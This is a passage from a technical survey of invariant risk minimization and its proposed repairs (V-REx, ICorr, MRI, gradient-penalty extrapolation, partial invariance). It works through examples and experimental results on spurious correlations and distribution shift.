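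Full IRM works better with few environments, but only under a strong assumption about how they vary. Kamath and colleagues consider finite sets of inputs and labels whose probabilities depend on a parameter, such as β. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, which roughly means that their values over a small range determine them everywhere, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. If the functions are only continuous, even a whole interval of training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can start to change differently just outside it.

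The exact constraint is also sensitive to sampling noise. With a digit error of 25% and colour errors of 10%, 20% and 30%, scalar IRM finds the digit-based predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed these rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise, and scalar IRM then returned the zero predictor. The change had little effect on IRMv1 at small λ, but as λ increased, its solution abruptly dropped to zero.

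### Choosing the worse of two invariant features

Full IRM can also identify every invariant predictor and still select a poor one. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the label is +1 or −1, and two features take the values −1, 0 and 1. X₁ takes each value with equal probability. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3 across environments. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ and 0.3·X₂ given X₂, so each feature is invariant on its own. The relation between the label and the two features together changes with θ, so no invariant predictor uses both.

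The predictor 0.3·X₁ has a loss (half the squared error) of 0.47 in every environment, while 0.3·X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. The second loss varies because X₂ is uninformative when it is 0, and θ controls how often that happens. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM picks X₂ because 0.3·X₂ has the lower loss in each of them. The loss of 0.3·X₂ is 0.461 at θ = −0.1, but it approaches 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero, as θ approaches 1/3.

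The gap is small in this example, but it does not depend on the gradient penalty or a restricted w. It arises because IRM requires a stable relation between feature and label but does not constrain how often the feature's informative values occur. Requiring the joint distribution of feature and label to be the same in every environment would exclude X₂, but it would also exclude every feature whenever label frequencies differ between environments, as disease rates do between hospitals.

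### When the training loss is close to zero

IRMv1 has a further weakness that appears when a model fits its training data too well. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove it in a few lines. Let R be the risk in one environment, g its derivative with respect to the multiplier w, and L a bound on how fast that derivative changes. Moving w by g/L against the gradient lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). Since the loss is never negative, the risk cannot fall by more than R, and therefore

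g² ≤ 2L·R

A model with almost no training loss has almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. A large network can memorise every training label, including the randomly flipped ones in Colored MNIST. For squared loss, its output f then equals the label y on every example, so the derivative in the penalty, the average of 2f(f − y), is exactly zero whether the network relies on the digit or the colour.

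The theorem requires only a non-negative loss and a finite L, so it applies far beyond any particular data model. It doesn't establish whether training reaches such a state. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiment on Colored MNIST, the penalty did approach zero late in training while test accuracy stayed below that of their modified methods. But IRMv1 still scored 64.7% with ResNet-18, an image network of about 11.7 million parameters, against 30.9% for ERM. Its score was only about one point higher, at 65.7%, with a network of about 0.3 million parameters. Yoshida and Slavakis chose the training settings using data from the test environment, which probably inflates these scores.

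Zero loss can also arise without memorising, when the invariant features completely determine the label Y. IRM aims to make Y independent of the environment given Φ(X). If Φ(X) includes features that determine Y, the environment adds no further information about Y, so the condition holds whatever else Φ(X) contains. Even a representation that keeps the entire input, including the background, satisfies it.

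For instance, suppose a shape feature s always equals the label, while a background feature b equals the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in another. Both features take values of ±1. The classifier that takes the sign of s + 0.5b makes no mistakes in either environment, since the background never outweighs the shape. With cross-entropy, scaling up its outputs drives both the risk and the derivative towards zero. If a new camera records the background as ±3, the classifier gets the label wrong whenever shape and background disagree.

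This failure occurs only on test inputs outside the training range, because the classifier would remain correct with b = ±1. IRM adds no pressure to drop the background here, but that doesn't make it worse than ERM, which might well learn the shape rule by itself. In Colored MNIST, the pressure comes from flipping 25% of the labels, which makes the digit an imperfect predictor and lets colour add information that varies between environments. IRM may exert much less of this pressure on photographs that people label by looking at the animal.

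### Different environments help more than additional ones

In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more environments than spurious features, provided that the means are linearly independent. Dropping that condition can help or hurt. An exact copy of an environment only repeats a constraint, so a hundred copies of one hospital constrain IRM no more than the original does. But suppose two environments have equal variances and opposite spurious means, μ and −μ. A weighted sum of spurious features with mean m in one environment has mean −m in the other, so it is stable only if m = 0. These two environments leave IRM no useful spurious combination, even if there are a thousand spurious features.

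Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, made this comparison directly in a simulation, though with a different method. For each input, their method weighs whether the input helps produce the label, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or the label helps produce the input, with a separate coefficient in each environment. They generated ten inputs, of which one, two or three were invariant, with 25, 50 or 100 observations per environment. After the first environment, they added one that copied its spurious coefficients, then one that flipped all their signs, then two that varied them moderately. They repeated each setting 100 times.

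Adding the flipped environment improved recovery of the exact invariant set much more than adding the copy. Three environments of 25 observations each, including the flipped one, gave better recovery than two identical environments of 50 each, despite having fewer observations in total (75 against 100). When the environments were identical, recovery was poor at every sample size with one invariant input, but became possible as the sample grew with two or three, because the method also uses the dependence among the inputs. A standard Bayesian regression on the pooled data improved little with any of the added environments.

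The simulation favours the method because the data came from the same simplified model that the method fits. Copies also helped the method a little, which the paper attributes partly to a prior, absent from IRM, that penalises separate coefficients more heavily as the number of environments grows.

Yoshida and Slavakis tested IRMv1 itself on a larger problem similar to the two-input example, with five invariant and five spurious inputs. The number e sets the scale of the invariant inputs and of the noise in the spurious ones. The correct weights are 1 on each invariant input and 0 on each spurious one, and the table gives the mean squared distance of the learned weights from these values.

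| Values of e in training | Error in invariant weights | Error in spurious weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.57 |

Five similar environments gave larger errors than two very different ones. In the last two rows, the error for the invariant weights is above 1, which is the error the model would get by setting them all to zero. These are averages over only three runs, and the runs in the first row varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.84 for the invariant weights), so the ordering is more reliable than the exact values.

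## Do other penalties and training procedures repair IRM?

Most proposed repairs keep IRM's aim but replace its gradient penalty or add a second one. Each fixes a particular failure, usually by assuming that something else, such as the amount of label noise or how often each label occurs, stays the same in every environment.

### Equal risks in every environment

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, compare the risks themselves instead of their gradients. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

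Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β·Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f))

where m is the number of training environments and β ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. At β = 0 this is ERM. A model that relies on colour in Colored MNIST has a lower risk where colour is more reliable, so the variance term penalises it. Making the risks equal can mean raising the risk in the easiest environment.

The word "extrapolation" comes from a second version, MM-REx, which minimises the largest value of Σₑ λₑRᵉ(f) over all weights λₑ that sum to 1 and are no smaller than a chosen λ_min. If λ_min is negative, the weighted combinations include more than mixtures of the training data. In Colored MNIST, the reliability of colour is 80% and 90% in the two training environments, and the weights 8 and −7 give 8·80% − 7·90% = 10%, its reliability in the test environment. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so the same combination of the two training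 risks equals the test risk. The weights −7 and 8 would give 160%, which no real dataset could have, so MM-REx also guards against impossible environments. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

V-REx completely fixes one failure of IRMv1, its reliance on colour in the two-bit task with a digit error of 10%. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) solve this task for V-REx as β grows without limit in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*. A linear predictor has equal risks in both environments only if it puts no weight on colour or a weight of 1.25 on the digit. Of these predictors, 0.8 times the digit bit has the lowest training loss, and its loss is 0.18 in every environment.

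Krueger and colleagues also claim that V-REx handles covariate shift better than IRM. If only the input distribution changes, the whole input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM gives no reason to prefer one model to another. V-REx still gives more weight to the environment with the higher risk. To test this, they made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in how common certain classes, digits or shades of colour were. V-REx beat IRM in all three. They then tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, no IRM run exceeded 50% accuracy, while V-REx exceeded it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of runs for the three variants. Most V-REx runs also failed, and a user without test data would struggle to tell which ones had worked.

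V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on the original Colored MNIST, compared with 66.9% for IRM. V-REx used settings from the IRM experiment that had been selected using the test environment.

Krueger and colleagues also prove that a linear model with equal risks across environments must recover the causal weights if the environments include three different interventions on every input, each fixing that input at a constant. The proof also assumes that the unavoidable prediction error is the same for all inputs. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theory behind V-REx inadequate and proposed a slightly different penalty with a rule for choosing its weight. Their method also finds an invariant predictor only under certain conditions.

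### When one environment has noisier labels

V-REx cannot distinguish error caused by a poor fit from error caused by unpredictable noise in the label Y. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that when this noise differs between environments, V-REx performs poorly and IRM succeeds.

A small variation on the two-input example shows why. Let X₁ have variance 1 everywhere, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance s², and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. One environment has s² = 1 and the other s² = 4. The risk of the predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂ is

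(a + b − 1)² + s²·(b − 1)² + b²

The risk is equal in the two environments only if b = 1. It is then a² + 1, which is lowest at a = 0. With a large enough β, V-REx therefore discards the cause X₁ and predicts Y from its effect X₂ alone.

| Predictor | Risk at s² = 1 | Risk at s² = 4 | Variance of risks | Covariance with Y at s² = 1 | Covariance with Y at s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
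| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.29·X₁ + 0.71·X₂ (ERM) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.015 | 1.71 | 3.86 |

If the noise variance in X₂ later rises to 100, the V-REx predictor's error rises from 1 to 100. ERM's predictor puts less weight on X₂, so its error is lower, at about 51 when s² = 1.

The last two columns of the table suggest a different quantity to hold constant. The invariant-correlation method of Jin and colleagues, ICorr, minimises

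Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ·Var(ρ¹(f), …, ρᵐ(f)), with ρᵉ(f) = Eᵉ[(f − Eᵉ[f])·Y]

They call ρ a correlation, but it is a covariance because they don't divide by the standard deviations. In the example, ρ = a + b·(1 + s²), which is the same in both environments only if b = 0. Minimising the risk then gives a = 1, the correct predictor. The label noise is independent of X₁, so it doesn't affect ρ for X₁.

IRMv1 also solves this example, since X₁ and the constant zero are the only linear predictors with zero gradient penalty. ICorr has an advantage over IRMv1 when each environment adds its own noise to the inputs, which is the situation Jin and colleagues designed it for. In their version of the two-bit task, the noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other. The best multiple of the noisy digit bit is then 0.76 in the first environment and 0.78 in the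 second. No non-zero multiple is optimal in both, so IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty predicts zero, and so does V-REx. ICorr predicts from the digit and ignores the colour. Its loss on clean data is 0.1805, against 0.18 for the best digit-based predictor.

On Colored MNIST, Jin and colleagues added noise to one of the two training environments and averaged the accuracy on clean test images over 100 runs. They counted only test accuracies below the corresponding training accuracy, a rule taken from the V-REx experiments. Without noise, V-REx (69.0%) and ICorr (68.3%) were about equal. At a noise variance of 0.5, ICorr scored 53.7%, V-REx 43.2%, IRMv1 36.9% and ERM 35.4%. At a variance of 1, ICorr still scored highest, but its accuracy fell to 44.2%, which is worse than guessing.

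ICorr's theorem requires the invariant part of the label to have the same variance in every environment. The original two-input example violates this requirement because e changes the spread of X₁ as well as the noise. The covariance of X₁ with Y is e², which is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The only linear predictors whose covariance with Y is equal in both environments are multiples of X₂ − 2X₁, and the best multiple is zero. A strong ICorr penalty therefore leaves no useful predictor in this example, which IRMv1 solves.

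### Conserving the features given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the weakness of IRMv1 to the way it simplifies IRM. Full IRM requires the average label for a given output, E[Y | f(X)], to be the same in every environment. For squared loss, the scalar version only requires

E[f·Y] = E[f²] in each environment

Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the condition no longer holds any quantity constant across environments. Their alternative, which they call MRI (for "mirror reflected IRM"), swaps the roles of output and label. It requires the average output for a given label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same everywhere. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires

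E[f·Y] in environment 1 = E[f·Y] in environment 2

and likewise for further environments. If the labels average zero, this is the same condition that ICorr enforces.

For a linear model, the MRI-v1 condition is linear in the weights, so with squared loss the problem is convex and any local optimum is global. IRMv1's condition is quadratic, so it leaves several separate solutions. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear model if there are more environments than spurious features and the average products of those features with the label are in general position. The earlier linear result for IRM requires the same number of environments, but this proof allows non-Gaussian features.

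They tested the method on artificial images that overlay a coarse wave pattern and a fine one. The label is an angle. The coarse pattern's angle matches the label with probability 0.75 in every environment and is random otherwise. The fine pattern's angle matches it with probability 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, and is unrelated to the label in the test environment. If a linear model puts weight u on the coarse angle and v on the fine one, MRI-v1 requires 0.75u + v = 0.75u + 0.8v, so v must be zero.

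The regression experiment used the images themselves. The "oracle" is ERM trained on data in which the fine pattern carries no information about the label.

| Method | Training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.16 | 1.37 |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| MRI-v1, ordinary penalty | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.45 | 0.46 |
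| Oracle | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a multiplier for each constraint and keeps adjusting it while the constraint is violated, so it does not need a very large penalty weight. It alone reduced IRMv1's test risk from 1.00, the risk of always predicting zero, to 0.62. Part of IRMv1's poor performance on this task therefore comes from optimisation. The remaining gap, between 0.62 and 0.46, supports the argument that the constraint also contributes.

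On Colored MNIST, MRI-v1 improves on IRMv1 only in risk. In the better runs, MRI-v1 had a test accuracy of 65% and a risk of 0.64, compared with 66% and 0.69 for IRMv1. Accuracy is a coarse measure of invariance here, because a model can give some weight to colour without changing which label it chooses.

MRI requires both the labels and the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment. The example with two noise levels violates this, since the variance of Y is 2 in one environment and 5 in the other. The average of X₁ for a given Y is Y/2 in the first and Y/5 in the second, while the average of X₂ is Y in both. The full MRI condition would therefore reject X₁, the cause, and accept X₂, the spurious feature. The same difficulty would arise with hospitals whose disease rates differ. MRI also requires the inputs of different environments to overlap considerably. Huh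 and Baidya found that neither MRI nor IRM improved significantly over ERM on the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues or on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections.

### Games, bottlenecks and total variation

Another group of repairs keeps IRM's own constraint and changes how training enforces it or chooses among its solutions. IRM games recast the search as a game. Yoshida and Slavakis describe the goal as a Nash equilibrium over the environments' losses, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the basic set-up, each environment e has its own predictor wᵉ, the model uses their average w̄ = (1/m)·Σₑ wᵉ, and each player

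minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over wᵉ

If the predictors are unrestricted, one player can move the average w̄ anywhere. The game is therefore at equilibrium only if w̄ is already optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint. With Φ(X) = X₁ in the original two-input example, a slope of 1 is optimal for both players and the game reaches an equilibrium. With Φ(X) = X₂, the optimal slopes differ, so the players push their own slopes in opposite directions without end. The game avoids solving an inner problem to optimality at every step. But a combination of spurious features that is stable in all training environments still yields an equilibrium, so the game doesn't reduce the number of environments needed.

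Information-bottleneck methods address the case in which the invariant features fully determine the label, so that IRM's constraint gives no reason to drop anything else. They add pressure to keep as little information about the input as possible. In the version that Jin and colleagues analyse, the added term is

γ·Σₑ Σ_y Varᵉ(Φ(X) | Y = y)

which penalises the spread of the representation among examples with the same label. Variance here is a convenient substitute for conditional entropy, a measure of the information left in Φ(X) once the label is known.

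In the earlier example of shape and background, the shape feature s does not vary among examples with the same label. The score s + 0.5b, which includes the background, has a variance of 0.16 in the first environment and 0.09 in the second. The term therefore gives shape alone an advantage over this score, whereas IRM gave neither an advantage.

With noisy labels, the same term can work against the invariant feature. In Colored MNIST, the digit bit agrees with the label in 75% of cases, so its variance for a given label is 0.75. The variance of the colour bit is 0.64 in one training environment and 0.36 in the other. The term therefore penalises colour less than the digit, and the IRM penalty has to outweigh that difference. Input noise causes more trouble, because every non-zero linear predictor in the noisy two-bit task varies for a given label. Jin and colleagues show that a strong enough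 bottleneck penalty then leaves only the zero predictor. In Huh and Baidya's classification task with wave patterns, IRM with a bottleneck did significantly worse than MRI-v1.

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, draw on image processing. Total variation adds up how much a function changes over its whole domain, and removing noise from a picture often means finding a similar picture with less of it. Lai and Wang interpret the IRMv1 penalty as the average squared change of the risk with respect to w. They propose using the square of the average absolute change instead:

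- existing form: E[R] + λ·E[|∇_w R|²]
- proposed form: E[R] + λ·(E[|∇_w R|])²

If the derivatives in two environments are 2 and 0, the existing penalty is 2 and the new one is 1. If both derivatives are 1, each penalty is 1. The new form therefore penalizes one large violation less, much as its counterpart in image processing preserves a sharp edge while smoothing small fluctuations. It also applies to a wider class of risk functions, because it requires only that the average size of the derivative be finite, not the average of its square.

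Lai and Wang report competitive results on several benchmarks, but their reinterpretation assumes that the representation is already uncorrelated with the environment, which is what training is supposed to achieve. Both penalties are also zero exactly when the derivative is zero in every training environment, so as λ grows without limit, the new form admits the same false solutions as the old one.

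### Extrapolating the gradient penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis address similar environments and very large networks, two conditions common in practice. Both make it easier to reach a low training loss with spurious features, and their theorem shows that a low loss keeps the IRMv1 penalty small.

Their remedy applies the idea behind MM-REx and V-REx to the gradient penalty. MM-REx can extrapolate risks because risk is linear in the data distribution. The IRMv1 penalty is not linear, since it averages the derivative over examples first and then squares the result. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order:

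Jᵉ = Eᵉ[ |∇_w ℓ(w·Φ(X), Y)|² ] at w = 1

This quantity is linear in the data distribution and never smaller than the original penalty. They combine its values across environments in two ways:

- worst-case version: (1 − m·α_min)·maxₑ Jᵉ + α_min·Σₑ Jᵉ
- variance version: Σₑ Jᵉ + γ·Var(J¹, …, Jᵐ)

The number α_min is the smallest weight an environment may receive. If two environments have J values of 1 and 3 and α_min = −1, their weights are −1 and 2, and the penalty is (−1)·1 + 2·3 = 5. Without negative weights, the penalty would be 3. The negative weight exaggerates the difference between environments, as though the training data had included a more extreme one.

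In their linear simulation, both versions improved on IRMv1. Each cell gives the error in the invariant weights, followed by the error in the spurious weights.

| Values of e in training | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 / 0.69 | 1.15 / 0.58 | 1.01 / 0.56 |
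| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.74 / 0.37 |

The largest gain, a 72% reduction in the invariant error, came when the environments differed moderately. With the most similar pair, 0.2 and 0.6, the best method's error was still about 1, no better than setting all the invariant weights to zero.

The gains on images were smaller. Yoshida and Slavakis tested on Colored MNIST, on a similar task with coloured pictures of clothing, on VLCS, and on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. With ResNet-18, average test accuracy was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for the variance version and 68.0% for the worst-case version. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, plain ERM scored highest, at 76.7%. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged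 16.4% for IRMv1, 16.1% for the variance version and 15.2% for the worst-case version.

The better version depends on the size of the network. On Colored MNIST, the worst-case version did better with a small network (67.0% against 65.9%) but worse with ResNet-18 (66.8% against 68.1%). Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the maximum in its formula, because the environment with the largest J can change suddenly during training, which changes the direction of the gradient.

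The new penalty has two weaknesses that follow from its definition. First, even the correct predictor is penalised when labels are noisy. For squared loss, J is the average of 4f²(f − Y)², which is zero only if the output on every example is either zero or exactly right. In the linear simulation, J for the correct weights is 0.8 at e = 0.2 and 80 at e = 2. Second, a network that memorises every training label has J = 0 in all environments, and any weighted combination of these zeros is still zero, even with negative weights. More generally, the paper's argument, applied to single examples, shows that J must also shrink with the training loss as long as the outputs stay bounded. So extrapolation can strengthen the penalty while the loss is appreciable, which fits the experiments, but it doesn't remove the failure at zero loss.

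Bayesian and sparse IRM address overfitting more directly. Bayesian IRM uses a distribution over plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit, and requires invariance in that distribution. A match between environments that depends on a few chance examples should then count for less. In Yoshida and Slavakis's image experiments, Bayesian IRM averaged 68.8%, slightly above IRMv1's 68.2%, and reached 69.5% when combined with the variance version of their penalty. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to about four points on PACS. Sparse IRM removes network connections to limit how closely the network can fit the training data. If the network can no longer memorise the flipped labels, the training loss stays above zero and the IRMv1 penalty can still respond to spurious features.

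### Variation that the environments do not contain

All these methods compute their penalties from the training distributions, so they can only respond to differences between those distributions. If colour matched the label in 85% of cases in both training environments of Colored MNIST, it would also match in 85% of cases under any weighting of the two environments that sums to 1, even weights of 8 and −7. V-REx, ICorr and MRI-v1 would have nothing to equalise, and colour would count as an invariant feature under the full IRM constraint.

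A small difference between the training environments helps only with a lot of data. If their figures were 80% and 81%, the weights would have to be 71 and −70 to reach the test environment's 10%. With independent samples of equal size, the random error in the combined risk would be about 100 times that of a single environment's risk, compared with about 11 times for the original 80% and 90%.

Extrapolation also extends only the differences that already exist between environments. Suppose that label 1 went with thicker pen strokes equally often in both environments, while the reliability of colour varied. Every weighted combination of the environments would preserve the link between thickness and label, however extreme the link between colour and label became. To break the link with thickness, a researcher would need data from a source where thickness relates differently to the label, or outside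 knowledge that thickness is irrelevant. With that knowledge, the researcher could standardise the strokes before training, just as converting the images to greyscale removes colour.

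## What if the relationship to be learned differs between environments?

All these repairs assume that some features predict the label well and relate to it in the same way in every environment. Under concept shift, a real cause of the label can have a different effect in each environment. For example, an extra bedroom may add more to the price of a house built in one decade than in another. IRM discards such a cause as if it were a spurious feature, because no single predictor that uses it is optimal in every environment.

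### A cause with a changing coefficient

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, illustrate the problem by adding a second cause to the two-input example:

- X₁ and X₂ ← independent draws from Gaussian(0, σ²)
- Y ← X₁ + c·X₂ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
- X₃ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

Both σ² and c depend on the environment, and c is either 1 or −1. X₁ and X₂ cause Y, while X₃ is an effect of Y and is the spurious feature.

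For a linear predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂ + d·X₃, the IRMv1 penalty can be zero in two environments with the same c but different σ² only if d = 0. The penalty is then zero when a² + b² = a + c·b. This holds for both c = 1 and c = −1 only if b = 0, which leaves the predictors X₁ and 0. IRM over all environments selects X₁ because it has the lower risk. Within the environments where c = 1, the predictor X₁ + X₂ also has zero penalty and has lower risk than X₁, so IRM selects it there. The table gives the mean squared errors at σ² = 1.

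| Predictor | Error at c = 1 | Error at c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (IRM on all environments) | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ + X₂ (IRM where c = 1) | 1 | 5 |
| X₁ − X₂ (IRM where c = −1) | 5 | 1 |
| 0.33·X₁ + 0.67·X₃ (ERM on both groups) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Dropping X₂ doubles the error compared with using the right predictor for each group. ERM has a lower error than either as long as X₃ stays reliable, but its error rises to about 45 if the noise variance in X₃ increases to 100.

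With c = ±1, the average effect of X₂ is zero, so no single weight on X₂ would help across both groups. But IRM also drops X₂ when its coefficient keeps the same sign and changes only moderately, for example from 1 in one group to 2 in the other. Predicting with X₁ alone then gives errors of 2 and 5, while X₁ + 1.5·X₂ would give an error of 1.25 in both groups.

Variation in c also does not reveal that X₃ is spurious. If σ² is 1 everywhere and only c changes, X₁, X₃ and Y have the same joint distribution in every environment. The ERM solution in the table satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM discards the cause X₂ and keeps the spurious X₃.

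Other forms of invariance also discard predictive information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) considers four environments in two pairs. In one pair, X₁ equals the label and X₂ is noise; in the other, the roles are reversed. If a representation must have the same distribution for a given label in all four environments, it has to suppress at least one of the two predictive features. Suppose that all values are ±1 and the noise takes each value with equal probability. A representation can then keep the common value when X₁ and X₂ agree and nothing when they disagree, which allows 75% accuracy. Separate predictors for the two pairs would reach 100%. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) shows more generally that if features must have the same joint distribution with the label in every environment, the training risk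 rises by at least the amount of label information they discard.

### Partial invariance

Choraria and colleagues propose partial invariance, or P-IRM, which requires invariance only within a group of similar environments. The user picks a reference environment that resembles the one where the model will work, and selects the training environments closest to it. P-IRM then solves

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over e in E₁

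subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e in E₂

In the "partitioned" version, E₁ and E₂ are both the selected group. In the "conditioned" version, E₂ is the selected group but E₁ contains all the training environments, so the model learns from more data. But the extra data can undo the benefit. If the selected group has c = 1 but the risk gives equal weight to both values of c, the conditioned version returns X₁ alone, because X₂ does more harm in one half of the data than good in the other.

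The theory models Y as a weighted sum of N independent causes plus noise. Each environment draws its weight on each cause from a finite set of values. Only the set for X₁ has a single value, w₁, so X₁ is the only invariant feature. With an unlimited penalty coefficient, IRMv1 returns w₁·X₁ if at least one training environment gives all the other causes zero weight. This is because the unlimited coefficient forces the penalty to zero, and among zero-penalty predictors with weights aᵢ, risk falls as Σaᵢ² rises. In the environment where only X₁ matters, zero penalty requires Σaᵢ² = w₁a₁, which is largest when a₁ = w₁ and all the other weights are zero.

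Now suppose that the user wants to keep one more cause, Xᵢ, whose weight at test time equals its weight in the reference environment. An oracle, a hypothetical source of perfect information, identifies the training environments that differ from the reference in at most δ weights, with δ < (N − 2)/2. Let the weight on Xᵢ have k possible values, and let every other changing weight have more than αk, for some α > 1. If X₁ and Xᵢ are the only causes with non-zero weights in some environment of the group, IRM on the s selected environments recovers the weight on Xᵢ with probability at least

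(p/(p+1))^s, where p = (N − 1 − δ)·α/δ

For N = 20, δ = 2 and α = 2, p is 17. The guarantee falls from 89% for two selected environments to 56% for ten, because all the selected environments must share the right weight on Xᵢ.

Close environments are also rare in this model. If the weight on Xᵢ has two possible values and the other 18 changing weights have five each, only about one environment in three billion differs from the reference in two weights or fewer. A second theorem covers the case with spurious features and mixed inputs. It requires the selected group alone to meet the conditions of the original linear guarantee for IRM, so the total number of environments must be larger by a factor that grows as close environments become rarer. Choraria and colleagues concede that the worst-case number is infeasible, and rely on the observation that IRM often works with two environments.

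The method is more practical than this calculation suggests, because real environments are rarely independent draws. For a buyer looking at houses built in the 1970s, data on houses from the 1960s is probably more useful than data on houses from the 1910s. P-IRM depends on such side information about how environments are related, since without it the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of environments.

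### Tests on houses, texts and photographs

In their first test on real data, Choraria and colleagues used a linear model to predict house prices from 32 numerical features. Each environment consisted of the houses built in one decade. They trained the model on houses built between 1910 and 1970 and tested it on houses from four later decades.

| Method | Training decades | Average error | Error in worst decade |
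|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| P-IRM, partitioned | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| P-IRM, conditioned | 1930–1970 (constraint only) | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Partitioning clearly improved on IRM. But ERM's average error was almost as low as P-IRM's when ERM was also trained without the two oldest decades, so most of P-IRM's gain over ERM trained on all the data came from choosing more relevant data. The penalty may still have helped in the worst decade, where P-IRM's error was 0.09 lower than that of ERM on the same data.

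Two language tasks used classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model. The first task was to assign scientific terms in computer-science papers to six categories, with training papers from 1980–2009 and test papers from 2010–2016. The second was to decide whether a paper had appeared at AAAI or ICML, two AI conferences, with training papers from 2006–2017 and test papers from 2018–2020. "Recent" in the table means from 2000 onwards for the first task and from 2012 onwards for the second.

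| Method | Scientific terms | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, all years | 80.0% | 86.2% |
| ERM, recent years | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| IRM, all years | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| P-IRM, partitioned, recent years | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| P-IRM, conditioned on recent years | 80.7% | 85.3% |

Partitioned P-IRM beat ERM on the same recent data by 0.3 and 0.7 points. These gaps are smaller than the variation between the three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.6 points. The best result on the first task, 81.2%, came from the conditioned version with a constraint on papers since 1990. Choraria and colleagues consider it most useful in settings with little data, where discarding environments hurts a large model most.

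The image experiment used MetaShift, a collection of photographs tagged by context. The task was to tell cats from dogs when the test dogs were on shelves and the training dogs came from other contexts. Averaged over four sets of training contexts, accuracy was 62.4% for ERM, 66.6% for ERM trained only on the closer contexts, and 72.9% for P-IRM trained on those contexts. Invariance seems to have improved accuracy beyond the gain from choosing closer contexts, but P-IRM's accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 96.0% across the four sets.

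Partitioning was less successful when training and test photographs had the same contexts in different proportions. When minority groups made up 12% of the 1,700 training images, partitioning raised IRM's average accuracy from 63.8% to between 68.1% and 73.7%, depending on how many extra images the model received, but ERM on all the data reached 81.6%. When minority groups made up 1%, partitioning lowered IRM's average accuracy from 72.5% to between 62.9% and 68.7%.

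### The price of smaller groups

A smaller group has fewer examples and fewer environments that could reveal a spurious feature. Suppose the three-input example has three training environments, two with c = 1 (σ² = 1 and 4) and one with c = −1 (σ² = 1). IRM trained on all three gives X₃ no weight. If each group trains separately, the c = −1 group has only one environment, so IRM reduces to ERM and learns 0.5·X₁ − 0.5·X₂ + 0.5·X₃. The error of this predictor is 0.5 in training but rises to about 25 if the noise variance in X₃ rises to 100. The error of X₁ alone stays at 2.

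By the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, one group with six spurious features needs seven environments, so three separate groups need 21 between them.

Choosing similar environments can make misleading correlations harder to detect. *Computational–Statistical Gaps in Spurious Correlation Removal* (2026) also argues that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. Neighbouring decades are attractive for P-IRM because the effect of a bedroom has had little time to change, but the same is true of the misleading correlations.

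### One representation, several predictors

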